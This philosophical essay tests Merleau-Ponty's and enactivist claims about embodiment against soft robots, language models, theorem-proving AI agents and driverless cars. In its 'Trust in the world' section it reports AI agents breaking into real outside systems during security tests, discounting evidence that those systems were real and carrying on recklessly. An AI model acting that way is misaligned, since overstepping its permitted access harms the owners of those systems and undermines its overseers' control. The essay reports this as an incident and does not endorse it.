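In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio tried to link feeling to survival. Engineers usually make robots tough, but Man and Damasio proposed making them vulnerable, with soft materials full of sensors that would register pressure, heat and tearing. The robot would have to keep its own condition within limits, and it would learn to connect what it saw and heard with the effect on its body. They thought a machine that regulated itself this way might acquire a source of motivation akin to feelings.

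If such a robot brushes against a nail and tears its skin, the readings from the sensors around the tear change, the robot pulls back, and it avoids nails afterward. This is a clear advance on a robot that keeps numbers within an arbitrary range, because the tear is real damage that makes the robot work less well. The robot's own construction also gives it a reason to treat nails differently from cushions.

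Enactivists will answer that the robot can be vulnerable without being precarious. If its skin tears, its motors still exist, and a technician can glue a patch on next week. When an animal's skin fails to heal, infection can kill the cells that would have repaired it. The robot would be more like the animal if it had to rebuild its own skin from materials it found, and if its motors decayed without the same materials. With enough changes of this kind, it would become difficult to say what a bacterium had that the robot lacked, apart from its chemistry. Enactivists define autonomy by organization rather than chemistry, so their argument rules out most existing robots more convincingly than it rules out artificial systems in general.

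An observer could measure the damage and the robot's avoidance, but whether the robot felt the tear would still be an open question. Merleau-Ponty's account has the same difficulty. It requires someone to experience the agreement between "what we aim at and what is given", but he never said what that experience takes.

### Whether death is what makes things matter

The enactive account makes mortality central, but much of what matters to people has little to do with staying alive. Schneider became distraught when his toothbrush leaned the wrong way in its glass. Hunger strikers care about something enough to starve for it. A toothache would surely matter even to someone who could not die. These cases suggest that a being need not be at risk of death at every moment for things to matter to it, though they don't show that it could care about anything if nothing in its history had ever been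 at risk.

Di Paolo replied from within the enactive framework, suggesting that a habit also keeps itself going. A person who walks the same way home every evening strengthens the tendency to do so, and the habit fades if they stop. A habit can go well or badly by its own standard, separate from the person's survival, which would explain the toothbrush. This makes the theory more believable as an account of human life and brings it closer to Merleau-Ponty, who saw the body as largely a set of acquired habits.

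It also makes the requirement easier for machines to meet. A robot with no metabolism might still have habits that lasted only as long as it kept practising them, and that it worked to protect. The 2010 robot doesn't meet this requirement, because its connections never fade from disuse. Once its activity is within bounds, the rule leaves them unchanged, even if the robot never detects another light.

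## Large language models: whether text alone carries meaning

A language model has even less to maintain than that robot, yet it can explain why a toothbrush leaning the wrong way might upset someone. If enactivists are right that sense-making belongs to beings with something to lose, the model's explanation must come from people who had something to lose and wrote about it. Merleau-Ponty's writings on language support different answers about how much meaning could pass from those people to the model through text.

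### How a language model learns

Engineers first train a neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's connections after each prediction, as it did for the network that learned the letter A. The engineers then train the network on answers written by people and on people's ratings of its own answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Developers also train newer models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Most leading models also accept images, which software converts into numbers that the network processes alongside the words. The phrase "text alone" therefore describes the models of 2022 better than today's, although those earlier models also learned from the ratings of people, who have bodies.

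### Speech as a gesture

In *Phenomenology of Perception*, Merleau-Ponty again argues against both intellectualists and empiricists. Intellectualists think that a speaker first has a complete thought and then puts it into words. Empiricists think that stimuli and associations call up the words. De Palo (2023), in *Field of experience, dialogue, and encroachment in Merleau-Ponty*, quotes his summary of the empiricist view, in which words simply flow without anyone meaning to say anything. Merleau-Ponty thought this was a hopeless description of a person, but many people would now describe a language model this way.

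Merleau-Ponty himself held that speech completes thought. Someone who is worried about a plan often finds out what the worry is by explaining it at a meeting. In a 1951 lecture, he described the intention to say something as at first only a definite gap for words to fill. The speaker can tell that a word doesn't fit the gap before they can say which word would.

Merleau-Ponty also thought that a word is a kind of gesture, and that we understand it much as we see the anger in a shaken fist, by taking up the speaker's attitude toward a shared situation. A visitor to a foreign country begins to understand the language by joining in with what people are doing. If they hear the same word whenever someone holds a door open, they will soon use it themselves.

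Merleau-Ponty rejected the objection that words are unlike gestures because gestures are natural and words are conventional. He replied that shouting in anger is no more natural, and no less conventional, than calling a table a table. That is an exaggeration, since foreigners recognize one another's angry shouts much more easily than one another's words for furniture. But he needs only the weaker claim that people learn what words mean within a life they share. If that claim is right, a language model is badly placed, because it has received the words without sharing that life.

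Merleau-Ponty distinguished spoken speech, which reuses established meanings, from speaking speech, which brings a new one into being. The usual examples of speaking speech are poets and children saying their first words. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Ontology of Language and Expression*, argues that Merleau-Ponty was describing two dimensions of all speech, not two kinds. "Lovely weather" is a worn phrase, but a speaker can do something new with it by saying it to a friend who has just come in from the rain. If Kee is right, we can't attribute spoken speech to machines and speaking speech to people according to how original their sentences sound.

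### What Merleau-Ponty took from Saussure

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished *langue*, the system of signs that a community shares, from *parole*, individual acts of speaking. He held that a sign's value comes from how it differs from other signs. English speakers use "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, while French speakers use *mouton* for both, so "sheep" and *mouton* differ in value even when they refer to the same animal. Merleau-Ponty adopted this view around 1950. He wrote that signs "taken singly" signify nothing, and that each one marks a difference in meaning between itself and the others.

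Many scholars think Merleau-Ponty misread Saussure, though Foultier (2013) disputes this in *Merleau-Ponty's Encounter with Saussure's Linguistics*. On the usual reading of Saussure, the language system comes first and acts of speech merely apply it. Merleau-Ponty thought the system exists only because people keep speaking, and that they change it as they speak.

Merleau-Ponty's idea that signs mean through their differences is much more favorable to language models than his idea of the word as a gesture. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to words used in similar contexts. The lists for "mutton" and "stew" end up similar, as do those for "sheep" and "shepherd", although the model has had no contact with the animal or the meat. If signs do mean through their differences, a system that has captured those differences has captured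 much of what a language is. Merleau-Ponty would have added that the differences matter only to speakers with a world to talk about, but that claim comes from his account of gesture and perception, and the theory of differences doesn't require it.

Merleau-Ponty's criticism of what he called the "algorithm" also mostly does not apply to language models. In *The Prose of the World* (1973), an unfinished book published after his death, the word means an ideal notation free of ambiguity and history, of the sort some logicians had hoped for. The criticism applies well to the project of writing common sense down as a million formal assertions, but language models learned from ordinary writing, including its clichés and double meanings.

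### Whether a conversation supplies what the model lacks

The Hungarian philosopher Dániel Golden (2025) builds on this difference in *A mesterséges intelligencia nyelvi viselkedése* ("The Linguistic Behavior of Artificial Intelligence"), arguing that a language model embodies *langue*. He compares the relations among its words to a form in Merleau-Ponty's sense, like a melody that remains the same in a different key. He thinks the model doesn't speak by itself, but that its possible meanings become actual when someone chats with it, which is all that *parole* requires. In his view, the model needs no body for this, just as a reader can understand a novel without meeting the novelist.

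In his account, sense passes from perception to gestures and from gestures to language. The machine acquires this sense with the language and returns it in conversation. He concludes that we should look for meaning at the end of this process, in the exchange between the person and the machine. He also rejects the claim that a chatbot deceives people by pretending to be human, because listeners naturally give meaning to whatever anyone says to them, and a machine without intentions can't pretend.

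Golden explains well why a language model's output has meaning. If I follow a model's recipe and get a good soup, the recipe meant something. But the comparison with the novel supports his argument less than he thinks, because the novelist had a body and something to say. His argument shows that the conversation has meaning, but not whether it has any for the model.

Critics of language models sometimes compare their output to marks left on a beach by a wave that happen to spell out lines of Wordsworth. On this view, readers supply all the meaning. The comparison is unfair to the models, because their sentences depend at every point on what people have written, while the wave would produce the poem by coincidence.

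The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has proposed that a model builds a world of its own from the relations among words, without referring to anything outside. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, answers that the idea of such a closed world makes little sense. If a model writes that the last train to Lyon leaves at nine, the sentence is about the same train that I may miss. Merleau-Ponty's use of "world" supports Denson, because a consistent set of relations among words contains nothing that others could see from another side.

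### Patterns of use

Tom Froese, who had set out the requirements for enactive AI in 2009, later joined two phenomenologists, Durt and Fuchs, to explain why language models succeed without meeting those requirements. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* begins with a survey question about whether people had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences during the Covid pandemic. A reply produced by the early language model GPT-3 describes growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and adds that the writer had never experienced anything like them before.

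Durt and colleagues think the reply is convincing because human accounts of such experiences follow patterns, and the model had learned them. People who talk without a script rarely know how a sentence will end when they begin it. Their first words make some continuations possible and rule out others, and they draw the rest from a stock of habitual phrases without searching a mental dictionary. Durt and colleagues compare the result to a collage. A system that has learned which pieces people put together can, without having felt anxious, make new collages that readers understand.

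Durt and colleagues also use this point to answer the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form can't in principle learn meaning. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for, which lie outside language. Durt and colleagues reply that if form and meaning were so separate, it would be very hard to explain how rearranging forms could produce sentences that are both new and to the point. In their view, people's purposes leave traces in what they write, so a model captures part of meaning, though in a limited and distorted way.

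Durt and colleagues concede that, in a practical sense, models seem able to pick out the relevant facts in many situations, which Dreyfus had thought impossible without a body. They still deny that the models understand anything, because they think patterns in human language explain the performance better. That explanation is a reasonable default for the survey reply. It is weaker as a general argument, because patterns people have picked up could also explain much of what they say, and Durt and colleagues themselves explain it that way. The two cases differ because a frightened person's words also depend on the fear.

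### Functional and lived bodies

Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés (2026), in *Algorithms, Language, and Poetry*, doubt that a robot body would supply what is missing. They distinguish functional embodiment, in which engineers build a body and choose its surroundings to meet a design goal, from the lived embodiment of human beings, who are mortal, have feelings and are exposed to other people. A robot that learned the word "hot" from a temperature sensor would have functional embodiment.

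Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés also observe that the move from logical rules to neural networks changed less than it seems. Engineers still treat language as a set of patterns to exploit for prediction, and success still means a better score. They worry most that this may lead people to regard their own speech as a supply of signals.

The distinction is useful, but having a designer doesn't make a body merely functional. Breeders and trainers shape a guide dog for a purpose, and people choose most of its surroundings, yet it plainly has a lived body. A lived body differs from a merely functional one in its vulnerability and feeling, and the enactive arguments about these apply to a machine whether or not it can talk.

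### Context and co-text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt argues that language models have only "co-text", the words around an expression. He reserves "context" for the situation in which the expression is used, including who is speaking, to whom and after what. We usually rely on this context to tell whether "This is a very insightful paper" is praise or sarcasm.

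His main opponent is the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who uses the example of the *shehnai*, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and someone who has heard one played has a richer idea. But someone who has only been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also has some idea, because they can now connect the word to India, reeds and music. Manning infers that understanding meaning consists of understanding such connections, and that language models therefore learn meanings.

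Durt answers that the description helps us only because we already understand "oboe" and "India". A person who had access only to relations among unknown symbols would be like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows a rulebook to produce good Chinese replies without knowing Chinese. Babies understand something of what the people around them are doing before they learn any words, and their first words build on that understanding.

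This is a good account of how people learn, and it shows that Manning's example can't establish his conclusion. But it doesn't show that nothing else could learn the same things in another way. Durt also argues that a machine that only processes numbers cannot learn what the numbers represent, and that images don't help, because the model receives them in the same form as text. But the format of the input doesn't settle whether a machine can learn what it represents, just as it doesn't settle that question for the eye.

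Durt's best point is that we should ask how far co-text, the surrounding words, can make up for missing context, instead of asking whether models "understand context". He thinks it can do so remarkably well, because people wrote the text in contexts that shaped it. A sarcastic remark about a paper may be ambiguous alone, but if the next sentence says that the paper's author has discovered that water is wet, a model can tell how to take the remark. It can't tell if the only clue was a raised eyebrow that nobody mentioned in the text.

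### Meaning without consciousness

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, defend the models more boldly. They separate structural meaning, the relations among concepts, from phenomenal access, the conscious experience of meaning. People have both and so tend to confuse them. They argue that language models genuinely understand structural meaning, although the models experience nothing.

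Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi use the example of the mathematical idea of a group, which came from the conscious work of Évariste Galois and others. Once mathematicians had defined groups, the definition implied many properties, most of which nobody had yet thought of, and these held whether or not anyone experienced them. The authors conclude that meaning extends beyond consciousness, and that something could navigate it unconsciously. They agree with Searle that the man with the rulebook understands nothing, but they attribute this to the rulebook, which is too crude to model how concepts relate to one another.

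Mathematics is the most favorable case for this argument, and AI systems have since proved important new theorems. The argument is harder to extend to a word such as "nauseating", whose relations to other words seem to depend on how nausea feels. The argument also relies on research that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how the meanings of words combine and shift with context. On this account, meaning leaves statistical traces in the texts it organizes. A printed book would then contain these traces too, so finding them in a model's output doesn't show that the model understood what it wrote.

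Much of the disagreement is over what to call "meaning". Merleau-Ponty's *sens* is always the sense something has for someone, so structural meaning that nobody experiences would not count as *sens*. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi can accept that and say they were discussing something else. The two sides could still settle by experiment whether a lack of experience leaves gaps in the structure.

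### Rating flowers and justice

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues looked for such gaps across 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice". Two large surveys had already collected people's ratings of these words. In the first, 829 people rated words for seven general features, including how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to imagine they were. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced each thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's interior, and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

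The researchers first asked the model to what extent it experienced something by smelling or moving. It kept answering that it had no biological body, so they asked instead to what extent human beings experience it that way.

They then compared the models' rankings of the words with people's, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness. It scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm, which were among the models' best results for the body. Scores for the body weren't always lower, since GPT-4 scored only 0.64 for how exciting a word is.

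People's ratings also differ, so a fairer test is whether a model's ratings resemble one person's as closely as another person's do. GPT-4 passed for all seven general features, four of the six senses and two of the five parts of the body. The other three models passed for some general features and for none of the senses or parts of the body. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement came out worst because people may rarely describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

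Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people's ratings linked most closely with sight, and the strength of this link explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement. It explained 26 percent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Results for touch also improved, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the cause.

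### Closing the gap without a body

If lacking a body caused the poor ratings, training on more text should not improve them. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. For words outside that set, the similarity between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the similarity for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for movement also improved.

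Before this training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had almost no relation to people's (−0.08), even though the model can process images. So the ability to process images doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings for sight will match people's.

These results count against the idea that only a body could fill the gap Xu and colleagues found, but they don't show that the model acquired anything like bodily experience. The ratings it was trained on came from people with bodies. Some of what it learned from them may also have been how to rate, since its own ratings barely improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on similar information presented as questions and answers.

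Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a different gap in newer models. In *The Grounding Gap*, they asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever came to mind for an abstract word, a task psychologists had already given to people. For "art", a person might list a colorful painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into those about the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and mere verbal associations. They then checked whether the words that drew emotional answers from people, for example, also drew them from the models.

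The models' answers mostly did not match people's. Over 293 words, the best model reached a correlation of 0.38 with people, whereas two groups of people should reach about 0.97 with each other. The original participants were German and the models answered in English, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92). In the first experiment, the leading models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

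When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words for emotion, touch, movement and so on, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did score higher. The models could supply this information when asked, but it didn't shape what they produced unprompted.

This difference may resemble the case of Schneider, who had to work out analogies that others grasp at once. For people, the awe seems to be part of how the word "art" strikes them, while the models mention it when someone asks. A more mundane possible explanation is that developers train models to answer like helpful reference works. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this, since models that had not yet had this training were moderately closer to people. However, the overall pattern remained, and rewording the task did not remove it.

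### "Within reach"

Suppose Anna is sitting at her desk with a cup of coffee at the back of it. Text contains a lot of information that helps in judging whether the cup is within reach. People have written down how long arms and how deep desks usually are, and they warn one another to keep medicines out of the reach of children. A language model can use this to produce the answer that Anna will have to lean forward, or that she should ask someone else to get the cup if her arm is in a sling. It can also produce an explanation of what it means for a peace agreement to be within reach.

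Anna's body lets her see the cup as something to pick up, without her needing to put this into words. What she sees that way changes as her body changes. Using a mechanical grabber for ten minutes changed how people reached. Someone whose shoulder slowly stiffens may stop using the top shelf without noticing.

Comparing how accurately people and models judge distances isn't enough to show whether this difference matters. People can misjudge their own reach, as those in the virtual-reality experiment did, and a model given their measurements might well have been more accurate. Testing a model on well-known facts about the body wouldn't help either, because its training text may include them.

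A better test would use a bodily change that nobody has yet described. Researchers could have volunteers wear an unusually stiff jacket for a day and then say which objects in a kitchen were within easy reach. A language model and people who had never worn the jacket would try to predict those answers from photographs of the kitchen and a description of the jacket. If the model did as well as the people, text and pictures would be enough for this use of "within reach". If the people did much better, and larger models didn't catch up, that would be good evidence that having a body teaches something about the phrase that writing leaves out.

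Even a perfect score would show only how well the model judges what other people can reach. Testing whether "within reach" means anything to the machine itself would require connecting the model to a robot, secretly locking one of the robot's joints, and seeing whether the model stops calling the cup within reach after a few failed attempts. If it changed its answer only when someone typed in a report of the fault, it would still be relying on the surrounding text.

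## AI agents that prove theorems and do research: whether abstract thought needs a body

Merleau-Ponty thought that having a body helps people understand why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which is more surprising than the idea that it helps them understand the phrase "within reach". He also claimed that there would have been no ideas at all without beings who could move themselves. In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through long tasks, proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics without having bodies.

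### The geometer and the triangle

Merleau-Ponty discusses geometry in his chapter on the cogito, Descartes' "I think", after arguing that people can be wrong even about their own feelings. Someone may discover, for example, that they loved only a person's smile. A follower of Descartes can answer that pure thought is different, because someone working through a proof seems to have every step fully in view.

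Merleau-Ponty chooses the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. He extends side BC of a triangle ABC beyond C, then draws a line through C parallel to AB. Three angles now lie next to one another at C. The first is the triangle's own angle at C. The second, between AC and the new line, equals the angle at A because AC crosses two parallel lines. The third, between the new line and the extension, equals the angle at B because BC crosses the same parallel lines. Together the three form a straight line, so the triangle's angles add up to two right angles.

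Merleau-Ponty compares a geometer adding lines to a triangle with a child who adds lines to a drawing and calls it a house, then a boat, then a man. Unlike the child's drawing, the triangle remains the same triangle throughout. Intellectualists explain this by saying that the geometer is thinking about the essence of the triangle and uses the drawing only as an aid.

Merleau-Ponty replies that no definition of a triangle contains the two extra lines. The geometer has to see that this figure can be continued in this way. He argues that a word like "extend" has meaning only because the triangle lies in a space with an up and a down, and that "direction" has meaning only because the geometer can take up a position at one point and head for another. He concludes that "the subject of geometry is a motor subject" (p. 406). The geometer can sit still, since tracing the lines "virtually" with the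 body is enough.

Merleau-Ponty is right that the definition doesn't supply the construction, but something other than movement might supply it. A program could hold a list of permitted steps, such as joining two points or drawing a parallel, and try them in turn until the angles matched. Merleau-Ponty knew that logicians could rewrite proofs as sequences of formal steps. He thought they could do this only after somebody had seen why the result was true, and that intuition is "always the place where certainty is established". He rejected the reply that this claim describes only the psychology of discovery.

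### Schneider's arithmetic

Triangles are a favorable example for a philosopher of movement because one can draw them. Halák (2021), in *Embodied higher cognition*, extends the argument to numbers and language using the case of Schneider, whose difficulties went well beyond pointing. Schneider knew what triangles and squares were, but he could not see that four identical right-angled triangles with two equal sides make a square, because one has to turn them so that their right angles meet in the middle. He could tell that 7 was greater than 4 only because it came later when he counted. He could correctly halve a number and double the result, but he did not understand why this had to give him the number he started with.

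On Halák's reading, Schneider could follow the structures he had learned but could not reorganize them, as healthy people can. To add the numbers from 1 to 10, for example, one can pair 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on, which gives five pairs that each add up to 11, for a total of 55. Halák thinks that regrouping the numbers depends on the same ability as turning the triangles, and that this ability is fundamentally bodily.

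Merleau-Ponty also looked for evidence in Gerstmann's syndrome, in which brain damage leaves people unable to identify their fingers, calculate, write or tell left from right. He inferred that the hand supports calculation. The syndrome is weak evidence for this, because neurologists still disagree about whether the four symptoms form a syndrome. He didn't mean the physical hand, since people who have lost a hand usually keep their sense of what they could handle. Halák concludes that once the hand has helped establish a certain relationship to the world, a person can continue it by other means.

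This makes the theory more believable but harder to use against machines. If arithmetic requires reorganizing structures but not a hand, it is no longer obvious why it requires a body. Studies of injured people can show at most that the two abilities go together in humans. One might still have expected a machine that only manipulates signs to do mathematics as Schneider did, by following known procedures without finding new ones.

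### What the agents proved

That expectation was wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in about six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21 percent of these results were counterexamples, so the agents did not succeed mainly by trying cases until they found one.

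The work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a good test for Merleau-Ponty because the equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that blowup can happen with no outside force.

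*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the strategy of the November proof. A computer finds a flow that almost repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof shows that an exact solution exists close to it. Suppose, for example, that each repetition is half the size of the last. It then moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, infinitely many repetitions take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds in total, while the speed keeps doubling.

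Merleau-Ponty's account fits a human reader of this argument fairly well. A reader can't trace infinitely many whirls, but can imagine the first few and sense how they go on. Merleau-Ponty thought the essence of the triangle was likewise a "presumption of a completed synthesis", a confidence that the figure already has whatever further exploration would reveal. But the agents produced proofs without a body with which to begin the gesture of tracing.

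A result about prime numbers poses an even bigger problem for Merleau-Ponty. In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Tao reports that the proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians are now trying to extract its strategy. They had a formal proof before they had any insight into why the result is true, which reverses the order Merleau-Ponty thought unavoidable. His followers could suggest that the model worked out an informal argument first and formalized it afterward, but then a system that has never moved would have done what he thought only intuition could do.

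### Meanings the agents inherited

A follower of Merleau-Ponty can answer that the agents took their mathematics from people who had bodies. There is good evidence for this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of his, replacing a manifold (a kind of space that may be curved) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in another paper. He then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems with no obvious connection.

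The fluid equations have a similar history. Tao (2026) traces Alpöge and Buckmaster's September results, which also involved an outside force, to a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method builds up a flow by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples. The slower motion amplifies each set of ripples until they dominate the flow, and then the next set is added.

Merleau-Ponty would have expected this kind of inheritance. He wrote that a mathematical gesture "establishes a tradition", on which people can build even after they have forgotten the details. But he insisted that a formula on paper is useless to anyone who lacks "the inner power of interpreting it". Halák quotes his remark that knowledge is truly acquired only when a new movement of thought takes it up. Sauer called the solutions that reused his trick "deeply creative". If speaking speech means putting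 established signs to a new use, these solutions look like an example.

This reply explains where the agents' mathematics came from, but anyone who gives it concedes that something without a body can put mathematical meanings to new use. It also separates the agents from Sauer less sharply than it seems to, since he too learned most of his mathematics from other people. If someone insists that only Sauer really interprets the formulas, then we can no longer tell from what anyone does with them who can interpret them, and the mathematics is not evidence for either side.

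### Proofs that people do not yet understand

Others think the agents have not fully solved these problems. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians grasp what makes the result true, explain it to one another and use the ideas elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to the answer 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, though they grant that the Lean proof provides certainty and that OpenAI published a manuscript with it.

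The distinction matters to working mathematicians. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that the Navier–Stokes problem had little direct practical value, since engineers already model fluids well. He had hoped that AI-assisted work on it would lay the groundwork for further progress in the field, but he worried that a solution generated mainly by AI would spoil the problem as a source of new ideas.

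This reply gives up Merleau-Ponty's claim about certainty. People can be certain of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without anyone having an intuition of why it is true. A smaller part of his claim survives. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem. Leech and colleagues treat this as a separate check. For Navier–Stokes, that judgment requires knowing what it is for a fluid to speed up. Showing that another AI system couldn't make the judgment would take a further argument.

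The reply also concerns what people have understood so far, and that is changing. Tao says humans can already read a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, but notes that people could also hand the task of understanding and applying the new ideas to AI models. And if people don't understand a proof, it doesn't follow that its producer didn't understand it.

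### How people come to see a truth

The safest reply is that Merleau-Ponty was describing how human beings come to see that something is true. The mathematician Anderson (2026) describes this process well in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. A mathematician spends hours on examples, guesses at intermediate results, and learns why the guesses are wrong by trying to prove them, then suddenly sees how everything fits together. Anderson contrasts this with giving a problem to a model, adding a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two.

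Merleau-Ponty's text partly supports this reading, because he writes about the "experience of truth" and says that the geometer experiences the step from hypothesis to conclusion as possible. On this reading the agents don't refute him, since he made no claim about how else one might arrive at a proof, but he also no longer has an argument that abstract thought needs a body. His statement that there would have been no ideas without self-moving bodies (p. 411) can still be true as a historical claim that ideas began with creatures that moved, even though machines may now carry them on.

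The claim that mathematical thought is a kind of bodily movement is more convincing for triangles than for advanced number theory, even when applied only to people. It is hard to say what a mathematician would be tracing with the body while thinking about prime numbers. Mathematicians talk of approaching a problem or getting around an obstacle, but people also talk this way about negotiating a mortgage. The metaphors may come from movement even if the thinking is not a kind of movement.

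### What counts as a key finding

In all these cases, people had already decided which questions were worth asking. As Anderson notes, a problem is on a public list because a respected mathematician liked it enough to write it down. The statement of the problem also limits what can be relevant, since a trick is relevant if it helps to prove the theorem, and a checker can verify whether it did. Recognizing Sauer's trick as relevant among an enormous literature is still impressive, and the programs that faced the frame problem could not do this.

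Open-ended work provides less guidance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

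Dreyfus would have recognized why key findings are hard to identify. Which findings are key depends on what the readers are trying to decide, and no list of features defines this in advance. An analyst at Epoch knows which result will surprise colleagues because she has sat through meetings where they argued about the question, whereas a model has only what someone has written down for it.

But most of this looks like an ordinary gap in skill. The old programs failed completely outside the situations their designers had planned for, whereas these models did much of the work adequately and differed a good deal from one another. New employees also bury the main result deep in a report and stop at the first draft, and they usually improve when someone explains what the report is for. If models improve in the same way when told who will read the report and why, they lacked information or practice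 rather than a body. The models' preference for their own work is more worrying, because a model that can't tell which of two reports is better will have trouble correcting itself. But people also overrate their own work, so having a body doesn't prevent this.

### Trust in the world

People judge reports, but Merleau-Ponty thought they don't normally judge whether their surroundings are real. If I doubt that there is an ashtray on the table, I lean closer or put out a hand, relying on the table, the room and my arm. I could never finish verifying even the ashtray, because perceiving it always takes for granted more than I explicitly know. So doubt is always about something in particular, and it starts from a trust in the world that isn't based on proof. We rely on the same trust to discover errors, which we notice when something else in the world doesn't fit.

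Some AI agents have instead started by assuming that their surroundings were not real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They found evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly, though they showed no sign of trying to hide what they did. Anthropic doesn't compare this with Merleau-Ponty, and the comparison is limited because false instructions prompted the models' doubt, but it helps show what his "trust" involves. A person in a fire drill also assumes that the fire isn't real, but they never doubt the staircase, and they will probably change their mind about the fire if they start to cough. The agents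 had to infer from the replies of distant computers whether anything around them was real, and a good simulation could have sent similar replies. A human tester with the same false briefing and the same screen might have made the same mistake, though they could have telephoned someone to ask.

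## Driverless cars and robots: whether skilled movement gives a machine a world

A driverless car moves among people and can injure them, so it is in closer contact with its surroundings than an agent that exchanges messages with distant computers. Dreyfus used driving and chess to explain how people become experts, so his account provides a standard for judging what the car can do.

### From novice to expert

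In *Intelligence without Representation*, Dreyfus describes five stages through which an adult passes when learning a skill from an instructor.

1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour.
2. An advanced beginner also uses features that only experience teaches, such as the sound of an engine racing or straining. No description of the sound can replace hearing a few examples.
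3. A competent driver notices more than they can deal with and has to choose a plan that settles what to ignore. Nobody can provide a rule for every case, so the driver feels responsible for the result.
4. A proficient driver sees immediately what matters but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. An expert sees what matters and responds without comparing alternatives.

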